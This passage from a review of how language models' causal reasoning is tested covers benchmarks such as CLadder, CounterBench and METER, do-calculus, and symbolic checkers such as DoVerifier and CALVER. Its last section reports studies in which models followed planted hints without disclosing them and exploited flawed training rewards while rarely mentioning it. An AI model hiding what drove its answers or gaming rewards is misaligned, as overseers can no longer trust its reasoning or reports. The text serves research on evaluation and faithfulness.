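The forest does no better than chance on counterfactuals about noise-free systems, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning gets 94.0% right, so GPT-5.5 isn't using the forest's features on these questions. Collider questions have the simplest pattern in CLadder, yet GPT-5.6 Sol misses about 30% of them even with reasoning, which would be surprising if it had learned CLadder's patterns. Reasoning also raises the same model's overall score by 9 to 15 points. Exposure to CLadder can't easily explain that gain, since a model that had learned the patterns could apply them without much reasoning. These results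 suggest that the models calculate something, but they don't show that the models use a causal model.

The other evidence for shortcuts comes from Clarke and colleagues, who deleted the sentences that set out each question's background and graph. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, which they take as a sign that the models ignore information essential to causal reasoning. But about a quarter of the questions are about overall probabilities or correlations, which, as with the alarm clock, don't require the graph. For many others, a solver could guess the graph from the probabilities supplied. That guess would be an unjustified assumption, but a solver who made it could still know how to do the calculation.

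Deleting the numbers is a better test. Without them, the models had too little information to answer most questions, but still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Collider questions, which don't need the numbers, can account for only about 2 of those points. The rest could come from patterns in CLadder or from ordinary knowledge of the usual direction of familiar effects, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

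Clarke and colleagues also deleted single words, or parts of words, from questions about overall probabilities and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" reduced accuracy from 100% to about zero. Accuracy on a nearly identical question was only 8% before any deletions. This is strong evidence of fragile processing, but it may not apply to the high scores, which GPT-5.2 achieves with reasoning. These tests were apparently run without reasoning, since the model has the same label that Clarke and colleagues use elsewhere for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. It gets 74.9% of such questions right in that setting, compared with 99.1% with reasoning.

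The study shows that a high CLadder score is possible without causal reasoning, so the score alone is poor evidence of causal reasoning. Whether the best models get their scores that way is still unknown.

### Changing the question

One way to look for memorised answers is to alter a familiar question so that its answer changes. Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) automated this in *RE-IMAGINE*, using CLadder and three mathematics and programming benchmarks. Their system translates a question into a short program, changes the program, and runs it to get the new answer. A language model then describes the change in English. For the mathematics questions, the researchers also had a model translate each altered question back into code, and kept the question only if this code gave the same answer.

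Some changes to a question, such as new numbers or an irrelevant detail, keep the steps of the solution the same. Others add a statement that revises part of the question. The alarm example could add, "Suppose instead that the husband sets the alarm only 10% of the time." The chance of ringing then becomes 0.76 × 0.10 + 0.26 × 0.90 = 0.31, and the answer changes from yes to no.

Xu and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Llama and Phi families and found that accuracy fell on the altered questions, and fell further when the logic changed more. They interpret this as a sign that the models rely partly on recall. This interpretation is most persuasive when only the numbers change, because the new question should be as hard as the old one. A question with an added revision has an extra step, so a system that reasons imperfectly would do worse on it even if it had memorised nothing.

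Changing the numbers is also a weak test for CLadder's shortcuts. A solver that compares the first two probabilities will compare the new ones and usually still be right. To expose that solver, a tester needs questions where the comparison gives the wrong answer. In a variant of the supplement example, let the chance of good health be 0.3 − 0.1X + 0.6Z, so that the supplement does harm. If 80% of takers exercise and 20% of non-takers do, takers are healthy 68% of the time and non-takers 42%. The simple comparison suggests that the supplement helps, but the correct calculation shows that it lowers everyone's chance of good health by 10 percentage points.

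### The disagreement over CounterBench

Clarke and colleagues used a second benchmark, introduced in *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), to test whether success on CLadder carries over to similar questions. Its published version has 1,200 yes/no questions about noise-free causal systems. Each question describes five to nine events with invented names such as "Ziklo" and the causal links between them. The task is to determine whether the last event would occur if an earlier one had not. Half the correct answers are yes.

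Every commercial model that Clarke and colleagues tested scored close to 50%. GPT-5.5 got 51.9% without reasoning and 50.3% with it, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 49.3% and 52.1%. The random forest scored 79.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol can probably follow a chain of causes, even though these results, taken at face value, mean that the best models can't. It got 93.4% on CLadder's noise-free counterfactuals, which require much the same reasoning.

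Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) got very different results from the same benchmark. In *The Illusion of What If*, they report 83.57% for GPT-5.5. The other five models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 at 79.97%, scored between 76.74% and 85.71%. A gap of more than 30 points for the same model must come largely from how the two groups ran the test.

A faulty answer key is an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues had people evaluate the questions. All six models in Wang and colleagues' test agreed with the key more than three quarters of the time, which would be hard to explain if the key were badly wrong. Clarke and colleagues' copy of the key can't have been badly scrambled either, because the forest and the open models they had trained on CLadder beat chance on it. The best of those open models scored 71.5%.

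The instructions given to the models are a more plausible cause. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers. Chen and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain prompt and 75.8% when told to extract the causal graph and work through the problem in stages. Their own more detailed procedure raised Gemini 1.5 Flash from 68.0% to 89.9%. But GPT-5.5 with reasoning can work through a problem before answering, and it still scored 50.3%, so a lack of intermediate reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

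The wording of the questions may also matter. "X causes Y" doesn't mean that Y never happens without X. CLadder's opening instruction rules out unmentioned causes, but the question templates that Chen and colleagues print begin only with "We know that". A model that allows for other causes cannot work out the expected answer, and if it then gives the same reply every time, it scores 50%. On four of the five question types, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question. The cause of the scores near 50% in the newer results is not established. Counting the yes and no answers would show whether the same thing happened again, and adding CLadder's instruction to the questions would show whether the wording was responsible.

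Another fault of the templates is that a classifier can score well on them without following the causal chain at all. The forest's 79.1% is about what Claude Opus 4.7 scored in Wang and colleagues' test. The low scores and the high ones are therefore both weak evidence about whether these models can reason about counterfactuals.

### Questions about passages of text

Li and colleagues designed METER to compare Pearl's three levels more fairly. Earlier benchmarks usually used different situations at each level, so a low score on counterfactuals might just mean that those situations were harder. METER has 4,145 short passages, each with one question per level and five possible answers per question. In one of the paper's examples, a patient has a blocked artery that goes untreated for four hours. The questions are what caused the reduced blood flow, what would happen if doctors performed a procedure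 to open the artery, and whether the damage would have been smaller if they had found the blockage earlier.

| | Finding the cause or effect | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The human scores come from five students with a background in language processing, who answered the questions on 100 of the passages. Their scores fell by about 5 points between the first level and the third, while the two models' scores fell by more than 20. At the first level, the passage states or implies the causal relation and the reader only has to find it, so this level isn't quite Pearl's association.

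Models also chose different kinds of wrong answers at different levels. When Gemini 3 Flash failed to find a cause, it most often picked a statement from the passage that was true but irrelevant to the question. On counterfactuals, about half its errors were statements that the passage didn't support. These errors are consistent with the model filling gaps with general knowledge instead of keeping to the text.

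Two features of METER's design may exaggerate the gap between models and people. First, to prevent models from answering from memory, Li and colleagues kept only pairs of events that three language models, including GPT-5, all classified as causally unrelated when given the pair without the passage. This is a sensible precaution, but it also selects cases where the models' background knowledge suggests the wrong answer. Second, human annotators had already labelled the causes and effects used at the first level, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the correct answers for the other two levels, which annotators then edited and checked. Some of the drop in scores could therefore reflect less clear-cut questions, although the students' score of 91.0% limits how much. A few worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score from 73.1% to 77.5%, which suggests that some of its errors came from misinterpreting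 what kind of answer was wanted.

### Questions with no single answer

Many real counterfactual questions have no answer key. Wang and colleagues collected 220 of them for WhatIfBench from websites such as xkcd's *What If?* and forums about alternative history. The topics range from physics to the fall of empires. One question is what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Good answers can reach different conclusions, so Wang and colleagues mark the explanation rather than the conclusion.

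Another language model, GPT-5.4, marks the answers. It breaks each answer into claims and lists the causal links between them, then checks whether the answer states each link clearly and in the right direction. The process score is the percentage of links that pass. For the rubric score, the model rates the answer from 1 to 10 on requirements written for that question, such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two, on a scale of 100.

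GPT-5.5 came first of six models with 64.62 (65.94 for process and 63.31 for the rubric). Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.11 (63.39 and 54.82). Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault for every model was a missing or unsupported causal step. Drifting from the premise was also common in Claude Opus 4.7's low-scoring answers (30.3%), but less so in GPT-5.5's (14.5%).

The marking is fairly consistent. Final scores from the automatic marker correlated at 0.83 with human scores, compared with 0.94 between human markers. Because GPT-5.4 might give higher scores to models from its own family, Wang and colleagues repeated the marking with Claude Sonnet 5, which ranked the models in the same order and changed GPT-5.5's score by less than half a point.

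The process score measures whether an answer states a causal link clearly, and Wang and colleagues say that it doesn't judge real-world causal correctness. An answer can pass with a false claim if it states the claim plainly, and fail with a true one that it leaves implicit, so GPT-5.5's score of 64.62 doesn't mean that 65% of its causal claims are true. Wang and colleagues instructed the marker to be "adversarially strict" and to reject doubtful links, and there are no scores for human-written answers to show what a good result would be. The ranking of the six models also follows a general index of model ability, with a rank correlation of 0.94. With so few models this could be partly chance, but WhatIfBench may be measuring how well models write explanations in general as much as how well they reason about causes.

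### The "causal parrots" debate

Zečević and colleagues gave the sceptical position its name in 2023, when they called language models "causal parrots". In their view, a model's correct answers repeat causal facts that people worked out and that appear in its training text, such as that smoking causes cancer. Kıcıman and colleagues were more favourable the same year, reporting that models did well at identifying which of two variables affects the other and at answering everyday counterfactual questions. They argued that this ability could help analysts, but warned that the models also made unpredictable mistakes.

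The two positions are partly compatible. Records alone often can't show whether exercise leads people to buy supplements or the reverse, so an analyst who needs to know benefits from a correct answer even if the model is repeating it. But success on questions about familiar facts is weak evidence of reasoning because, as Clarke and colleagues note, such tests mix causal knowledge with causal reasoning.

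Newer results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the parrot view. One set of CLadder questions uses causal relations that contradict common sense, and another uses nonsense words, so a model can't find the answers by recalling facts about the world. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 95.2% on the first set and 94.1% on the second, about the same as on ordinary questions.

A sceptic can reply that the model has learned how to answer CLadder questions, rather than the facts in them. This objection is harder to refute, because students also learn to reason about causes by learning a correct general procedure from examples. The difference is how far the procedure carries over to other questions, and the evidence on that is mixed. Models do much worse than people on METER's counterfactuals. CounterBench should have been a direct test, but its results are too inconsistent to use.

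### Right answers, wrong answers and advice

A right answer is informative to the extent that other methods would have given a wrong one. A yes on the alarm question rules out almost nothing, since a coin toss would produce it half the time. If a model correctly rejects the harmful supplement across many cases with new numbers and graphs, it can't be relying on the comparison of takers with non-takers. It could still have learned a formula for that one type of problem. To find out, a tester would have to change the graph so that the formula fails, for instance by making exercise a result of taking the supplement. Even then, the score would not show how the model reached its answers. Checking each step of a written derivation by machine gives more information than checking a yes or no. Training models on executable causal systems gives researchers more control over the training data.

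A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the causal knowledge, or it may have misread the question, followed a different convention or had no room to work through the steps. Changing the prompt can distinguish some of these explanations. GPT-4o's CounterBench score rose by 23 points with step-by-step instructions, which showed that its first score was not the limit of its ability.

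Ability shown in a test also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it when giving advice. CLadder's questions supply the graph and the numbers, so a solver never has to decide whether the evidence justifies a causal conclusion. Okumura (2026) tested that decision in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, using six invented business cases in which two things were correlated but the evidence didn't show that one caused the other. The four models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were prompted either to scrutinise the evidence academically or to give practical advice. They withheld causal judgement in at least 91.7% of academic trials but in at most 18.3% of practical ones. Only one of 200 replies to requests for a concrete recommendation or a rationale withheld causal judgement.

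Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their practical advice "from the perspective of causal relationships". Depending on the model, between 71.4% and 100% of the revised replies expressed the missing caution. The models could therefore recognise the problem when asked to consider causality, but a manager who didn't already suspect a problem would have no reason to ask.

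## Machine checks of causal derivations and data analyses

A model can get a yes/no answer right by chance, but it is much less likely to guess a correct formula or numerical estimate. Some researchers therefore ask models for a causal expression, such as P(Y | X, Z), and have a program test whether it follows from a causal graph. Others have models analyse a dataset, then compare the result with a reference estimate computed separately. A person or another program has to supply the graph or the reference estimate.

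### The rules of do-calculus

Do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in 1995, consists of three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain interventions. Each rule applies only if the causal graph passes a path-blocking test called d-separation.

A path is any series of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path is open depends on which variables the analyst conditions on, meaning that the analyst compares only cases where those variables have the same values. There are three patterns to check:

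- In a chain, A → B → C, the path is open unless the analyst conditions on B.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the path is also open unless the analyst conditions on B.
- At a collider, A → B ← C, the path is closed unless the analyst conditions on B or on something that B affects, directly or indirectly.

A path is closed if any point on it is closed. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is closed. In every SCM with that graph, d-separated variables are statistically independent given the variables conditioned on.

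In the rules below, A stands for variables already set by intervention, B for the variables the rule acts on, and W for other observed variables. A and W can be empty. Each rule requires Y and B to be d-separated given A and W after certain arrows are removed from the graph.

1. **Adding or dropping an observation:** P(y | do(a), b, w) = P(y | do(a), w). Delete the arrows into A before testing.
2. **Exchanging an intervention and an observation:** P(y | do(a), do(b), w) = P(y | do(a), b, w). Delete the arrows into A and out of B.
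3. **Adding or dropping an intervention:** P(y | do(a), do(b), w) = P(y | do(a), w). Delete the arrows into A, then the arrows into every member of B that doesn't affect W, directly or indirectly, in the graph that remains.

The second rule is used most in practice. Removing the arrows out of B leaves only the paths between B and Y that run through B's causes. If these are all closed, nothing confounds the relation between B and Y, so seeing B and setting B give the same distribution for Y.

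The supplement example has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y, where Z is exercise, X is the supplement and Y is good health. We can test whether P(Y | do(X), Z) = P(Y | X, Z) by applying the second rule with X as B and Z as W. Deleting the arrow out of X leaves one path between X and Y, the fork X ← Z → Y. Conditioning on Z closes that path, so the equation holds. People who exercise and take the supplement therefore have the same 0.90 chance of good health whether they chose the supplement or were assigned it in a trial.

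The equation P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X) requires the same deletion and leaves the same path. But it doesn't condition on Z, so the fork stays open and the equation fails the check. For people who take the supplement, the left side is 0.60 and the right side is 0.78. When an equation fails the check, at least one SCM with this graph violates it, as a lemma in *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) establishes for all three rules. The equation can still hold by coincidence in a particular SCM.

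The rules also justify the weighted average that gave the right answer from records alone:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | do(X), z) P(z | do(X))
= Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z | do(X))
= Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

The first line follows from ordinary probability. The second uses the equation that passed above. The third line uses the third rule, which applies because making people take the supplement doesn't change how many of them exercise. With X = 1, the result is 0.60, as before.

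Pearl proved that the rules never produce a false equation. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) proves that they are also sufficient. As *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) explains, if no series of steps removes every do from an expression, the graph and the records do not determine its value. These steps may include ordinary probability operations, such as the sum above. However, *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) reports a related problem for which the rules are incomplete.

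Researchers have recently begun to put this theory into proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) formalizes the link between deleting arrows and intervening. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Semantic Separation*, prove that d-separation is equivalent to a definition that doesn't use probability, which helps explain why the test works. *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness* (2026) includes a small library that returns a proof along with its answer.

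*CausalSmith* (2026) explains that when Lean, a widely used proof assistant, accepts a proof, this means only that the statement follows from its stated assumptions and any axioms the proof uses. An author can declare a doubtful claim as an axiom, or write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will accept it. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so an outsider can look for such gaps, but the list doesn't show whether the assumptions are true of the world.

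### How DoVerifier marks an expression

CLadder's answer key includes a correct expression for each question, but a model may write a different expression that means the same thing. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, built a program called DoVerifier to recognise such answers. It works in four steps:

1. It converts the model's expression and the reference expression into a standard form, so that the order of the variables doesn't matter.
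2. It finds every expression that a single rule can produce from the starting one, running the d-separation test each time.
3. It repeats this from each new expression, skipping any it has already seen.
4. It accepts the answer if the search reaches the target, and rejects it if the search runs out of new expressions or hits a limit on the number of steps.

If a model writes P(Y | do(X), Z) for the supplement and the reference is P(Y | X, Z), DoVerifier accepts after one step. If the model writes P(Y | do(X)) and the reference is P(Y | X), none of the three rules can change the model's expression on this graph, so the search stops and DoVerifier rejects it.

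If the program has no bugs, acceptance proves that the two expressions are equal under the graph. Rejection is weaker evidence that they differ, because DoVerifier's formal language contains only single probabilities, and each rule turns one into another. The weighted average that gives 0.60 is a sum, so the language can't express it. He and colleagues argue that their system finds every valid equivalence because do-calculus is complete, but the completeness result allows sums, so it doesn't show that a search without sums finds every equivalence.

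The first test used more than 10,000 artificial pairs of expressions on random graphs with up to ten variables. He and colleagues made each pair by applying between one and four rules to a starting expression. With a limit of five steps, DoVerifier had 100% precision (every acceptance was correct) and 100% recall (it missed no equivalent pair). However, the pairs they describe are all equivalent by construction, so a program that accepted everything would have scored the same. The test shows that the search can recover derivations made with its own rules, but not whether DoVerifier rejects wrong answers.

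The second test used CLadder questions and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of expressions marked correct by exact match with the reference, by GPT-4o as a judge, and by DoVerifier. The last column shows the share DoVerifier marked correct after a round of feedback.

| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier | DoVerifier, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
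| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% | 98% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 80% | 58% | 84% | 87% |

Exact matching clearly understated how often two of the models were right. More surprisingly, the GPT-4o judge rejected answers that matched the reference exactly. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, these must have made up at least 22% of all answers.

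Most of the equivalences that DoVerifier found replaced an intervention with an observation. This is valid where the graph allows it, but it limits what the scores measure about the models. When nothing affects X, P(Y | do(X)) and P(Y | X) are equal, so a model that can't tell them apart gets full credit for either.

The source of the graph also matters. The models wrote a graph with each answer, and DoVerifier can run on a model's graph. If that graph omits the arrow from exercise to the supplement, P(Y | do(X)) and P(Y | X) are equivalent on it, and DoVerifier would fail to catch an answer that confuses them.

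### Whether the feedback is sound

In the feedback experiment, a program inspected each model's expression and graph without access to the reference, then sent the model one of four fixed messages. The model could revise its answer once. All four models improved, but He and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and warn that some of the gain may come from asking again.

The messages come from checks separate from the proof search and don't share its guarantee. The supplement example shows that each message can be bad advice.

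- **Mediators.** One message tells the model not to condition on a variable that lies on a directed path to the outcome from another variable in the expression. This is sensible if the other variable is the treatment, because conditioning would hide part of its effect. But applied as written to the correct expression P(Y | X, Z), the check picks out X, which lies on the path Z → X → Y. It would tell the model to drop the supplement from a question about the supplement.
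- **Confounders.** Another suggests replacing an observed common cause Z with do(Z). On the supplement graph this changes nothing, since do(X) has already removed the confounding. If age also affects both exercise and health, it changes the quantity. People who exercise may be younger than average, whereas people whom a trial makes exercise are not.
- **Bias.** A third warns that conditioning on Z may bias the result if Z is not d-separated from the outcome. Exercise affects health directly, so nothing can separate them, and the message warns against the one variable that the analyst has to condition on. Failing this test means that dropping Z would change the expression, which is often a reason to keep it.
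- **Irrelevant variables.** The fourth applies when every observed variable is d-separated from the outcome, and suggests using P(Y) alone. This drops the intervention as well. Given P(Y | do(X = 1), month of birth), the first rule permits P(Y | do(X = 1)), which is 0.60. P(Y) is 0.50.

These faults make it more plausible that re-prompting explains much of the improvement, although the messages may happen to suit the mistakes small models make on CLadder. A comparison group asked only to check its answers would help separate the two explanations. He and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

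### Choosing among several answers

A common way to improve a model's accuracy is to sample several answers and return the most frequent one. This works when the correct answers match, but many causal questions have more than one correct answer.

Suppose the supplement works by raising a vitamin level in the blood, and age affects health but does not affect exercise or supplement-taking. To estimate the supplement's effect, an analyst could adjust for exercise alone, or for exercise and age. Adjusting for the vitamin level would be wrong, because the supplement works through it. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example with this structure. Of eight sampled answers, two are "exercise", two are "exercise and age", one is "nothing" and three are "vitamin level". Half the answers are correct, but "vitamin level" wins the vote because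 the correct answers are split between two options.

Taking more samples can make this worse. If 60% of a model's answers are correct but split evenly among four versions, each version has 15%. If the other 40% are all the same wrong answer, that answer will almost certainly win a large vote.

Vaidya and colleagues replace the vote with a symbolic checker called CALVER. Each sampled answer must have six parts: the graph, the question, the proposed strategy, a record of the derivation, the computed result and the final answer. CALVER gives one point for each part that passes and returns the answer with the highest total, choosing the earliest in a tie. The strategy check is the main causal test. For an adjustment question, it deletes the arrows out of the treatment and tests for d-separation, as in the second rule of do-calculus.

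The main test used 126 problems from an existing benchmark, CLEAR. Each problem supplies a graph and accepts several answers. With eight samples per problem, CALVER chose a correct answer 42.1% of the time, compared with 30.9% for voting. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored 30.5%, and a language model acting as a judge scored 27.4%. Only 51.8% of the sample sets contained a correct answer, so no selection method could have scored higher. In a separate run with up to 32 samples, voting levelled off at 32.5%, while CALVER reached 57.9%.

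This comparison is partly circular, because CALVER chooses answers partly with the same test used to grade them. It mostly shows that checking validity works better than counting votes when a program can check validity exactly. CALVER still fell short of the 51.8% ceiling, apparently because a correct answer in a badly formatted response can score lower than a well-formatted wrong one.

Other tests keep the checker separate from the marking. In one, Vaidya and colleagues turned published causal networks into short narratives. CALVER checked each answer against the graph that the model had extracted from the narrative, and the researchers marked it against the original graph, which CALVER had no access to. Accuracy rose from 33.3% with voting to 50.9% with CALVER, even though the model recovered the whole graph only about a third of the time. An error in the graph matters only if it affects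 the paths relevant to the question. In another test, they used DoVerifier to pick the first answer whose own expression it could prove, which raised accuracy from 49.6% to 80.0% on 240 items.

CALVER has little advantage over voting when correct answers can't split the vote. On yes/no questions from CLadder and a similar benchmark, the two methods were always within two points of each other. CALVER also does worse than a simpler approach when a model can read the graph reliably. That approach uses the language model only to read the text, builds one graph from the samples, and solves the problem with an exact algorithm. It scored 96.7% on texts that described the causal mechanisms explicitly, compared with 82.4% for CALVER. On narratives with distracting details, the two were about equal, at 83.7% for the simpler approach and 85.6% for CALVER.

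In a test on numerical effects, 51 of the 585 sampled answers that passed all six of CALVER's checks were wrong. In 45 of these, the effect was too close to the decision threshold for the permitted rounding error. In the other six, the model had adjusted for the treatment itself. Vaidya and colleagues prove that under extra conditions that exclude such cases, any answer that passes is correct, provided that the supplied graph and probabilities are correct.

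They also found that incorrect samples for the same narrative tended to contain the same errors. The models' graphs agreed closely even when the combined graph was wrong, so agreement was a poor indicator of accuracy.

### Checking whole data analyses

A correct causal expression is only one part of a real study. An analyst also has to choose a design that suits the data, write code and obtain a number. Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALVERIFY*, test language models on this longer process, and score it in four layers:

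1. **Method recognition:** whether the model names the right kind of study design.
2. **Design specification:** whether it correctly states what to estimate, from which cases and under which assumptions.
3. **Executable implementation:** whether its code runs.
4. **Estimand recovery:** whether the code produces the right estimate.

An early trial with nine models shows why the last layer needs its own test. One task called for a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as students who narrowly passed or failed a scholarship exam. All nine models produced code that ran, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek, which come from different companies, both returned an estimate of 5.075 when the reference was 1.428. Each had called a standard statistical routine on a truncated range of data, leaving about 21 effective observations. The analyses looked ordinary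 and the two estimates matched, so the error was visible only in the comparison with the reference.

The first main experiment used 100 synthetic datasets. Seven models each wrote one analysis per dataset, and 426 of the 700 analyses ran. Of those, 66 (15.5%) failed the final check: 40 gave an estimate that differed from the reference by more than 50%, and 26 gave no usable estimate. The 50% tolerance is generous, and with a 10% tolerance the failure rate was 27.2%.

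The failure rate differed widely between models. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, accounts for 35 of the 66 failures. Without it, the pooled rate is 31 out of 381, or about 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 6 of its 94 analyses that ran, and GPT-5 on 4 of 76. Better models made this kind of error less often but still made it. The written conclusions gave little warning of an error. A simple keyword test found that they stated the true direction of the effect in 67.8% of correct analyses and 60.0% of incorrect ones. The models' own confidence ratings were generally no better at identifying the errors.

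Zhang and colleagues used the second experiment to try to locate the failures. For each of 23 published studies, they built synthetic data with the same structure. Nine models read a description of each study and committed to a design before seeing anything about the data. The models then wrote code to carry out the design on 20 datasets. In a parallel run, the researchers replaced the model's design with a reference design. This time an analysis had to match both the reference estimate and its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, within narrow limits.

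The models succeeded on 15.0% of datasets with their own designs and 51.5% with the reference designs. The design clearly mattered, but the reference version also specified conventions such as units and how to calculate the standard error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the design's effect. The conventions for standard errors don't explain the gain, since recovery of the estimate alone rose by a similar amount, from 21.1% to 53.6%.

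The 48.5% that still failed may reflect the difficulty of coding under restrictions more than poor causal reasoning. Each model had one attempt, a limit on output length and only a few permitted software packages. GPT-4o's code broke the rules in the same way every time, and none of its analyses ran with its own designs. In the 66 cases where a model's code ran under both designs, success rose from 35.9% to 98.5%. Those cases are a favourable selection, but they suggest that models usually got the right answer when they could run the reference design.

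A small pilot on six of the studies with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is consistent with this. With the reference designs, the model succeeded on all 120 datasets. With its own designs, it named the right method every time but didn't always specify it correctly. For one study, its design differed from the reference on four important points, and the code gave the wrong estimate on all 20 datasets even though it followed that design faithfully.

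### How far to trust the references

Agents based on Claude models drafted the reference designs and built the synthetic data for the 23 studies, while the researchers made rulings and approved the work in batches. The two Claude models tested also did best with those designs. Excluding those two models, the gain is still large, from 9.3% to 39.4%. Zhang and colleagues then built six more studies, for which success rose from 6.1% to 24.1%. But on the last two studies, the only ones where they had fixed every convention in advance, the whole gain came from the Claude models, while the other models fell from 0.5% to zero. These results can't show whether Claude models are better at the task or share habits with the agents that wrote the references.

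Scoring decisions also had large effects. Zhang and colleagues changed the scoring of the first experiment three times after collecting most of the outputs, and the share of running analyses marked wrong fell from 56.1% to 33.1% and then to 15.5%. For the second experiment, language-model agents compared the models' designs with the references. Only 12.3% passed at first, but 74.9% passed after the researchers stopped counting differences over details that the descriptions hadn't specified. The researchers disclose these changes and draw no conclusion from the level of the design score. The ranking of the models in the first experiment was the same under the first and last scoring methods, so it is more reliable than any particular failure rate.

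A flaw in the benchmark caused one failure in the pilot. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated an effect per $1,000, as its earlier output had specified, but the reference used different units, so the model's estimates and standard errors were about 1,055 times the reference values. An automatic comparison alone would have counted this as a mistake by the model. The researchers excluded the case and clarified the instructions.

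A reference estimate can also be one of several reasonable choices. Zhang and colleagues say that theirs is a fixed target for the benchmark and that other analyses may be defensible. A mismatch therefore shows that the model didn't recover that target, but deciding whether its analysis was wrong takes further inspection.

### What a passed check certifies

DoVerifier and CALVER certify that an answer is valid relative to a graph, but the graph may be false. If the arrow between exercise and the supplement were reversed, deleting the arrows out of X would leave no path between X and Y, and P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X) would pass. The same program would correctly reject 0.56 as the supplement's effect under the original graph and correctly accept it under the reversed one.

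CausalVerify has a similar limit. Its references exist because the researchers generated the data and fixed the method of analysis, and a new study has no such reference. A second analysis can expose careless errors, but two analyses can also agree and both be wrong, as happened with the shared answer of 5.075.

None of these checks establishes how a model reached its answer. DoVerifier searches for its own derivation, so the proof it finds may be unrelated to the model's reasoning. CALVER examines more of what the model wrote, including its graph and strategy, but it checks only the format and source of the derivation record.

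## Tests of whether written reasoning produces the answer

A chain of thought looks like a mechanism in plain view, but even valid steps may have played no part in producing the answer.

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates each one from all the text before it, so its answer can draw on both the question and its own reasoning. When asked for the supplement's effect, a model might take 0.20 from the last line of its reasoning. It might instead settle on 0.20 before writing anything and then write steps that lead there, or adopt a figure the user mentioned without acknowledging this. The text could be the same in each case.

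These possibilities differ in what causes what inside the model. The written steps are part of the model's input when it answers, so a researcher can edit them, have the model continue from the edited text, and see what changes, all without access to the model's activations.

### Altering steps, removing them and planting hints

Suppose the reasoning reads, "With the supplement the rate is 0.60. Without it the rate is 0.40. The difference is", and the model completes it with 0.20.

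One test is to alter a step in the model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match. Suppose a model reaches 0.20 by a calculation that uses 0.40, and the same calculation with 0.30 gives 0.30. If a researcher changes the 0.40 to 0.30, a model that relies on its text should answer 0.30. A model that still answers 0.20 may have ignored the text, or it may have corrected the error.

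In another test, the researcher deletes the steps that give both rates and makes the model answer immediately. If it still answers 0.20, it didn't need those steps. It might still use them when they are there, since a network can have more than one way of reaching an answer.

The researcher can also plant a hint by adding "I think the answer is 0.56" to the question. If the model reliably switches from 0.20 to 0.56, the hint caused the switch. The researcher then knows one real cause of the answer and can check whether the reasoning mentions it, but learns little about the other causes.

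*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in which prompts hinted at a particular answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed these hints to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that had followed a hint, and only one mentioned the hint. The others gave plausible arguments for the wrong option.

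*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, rewording it, or replacing it with meaningless filler. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely by task. On three of eight sets of questions, writing out reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, but on a set of algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time. On most tasks, the larger models tested relied on the text less than mid-sized ones did.

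Both studies predate reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For hints that a model arguably shouldn't use, such as an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

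The same study examined reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Disclosure rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers also built six training environments, each with a flaw that let the model earn rewards for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

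If a model's explanation doesn't mention a hint that affected its answer, the explanation is incomplete, but the written steps may still have helped produce the answer. For example, the hint might have led the model to write biased reasoning, which the model then followed to its conclusion.

### A causal graph of the reasoning process

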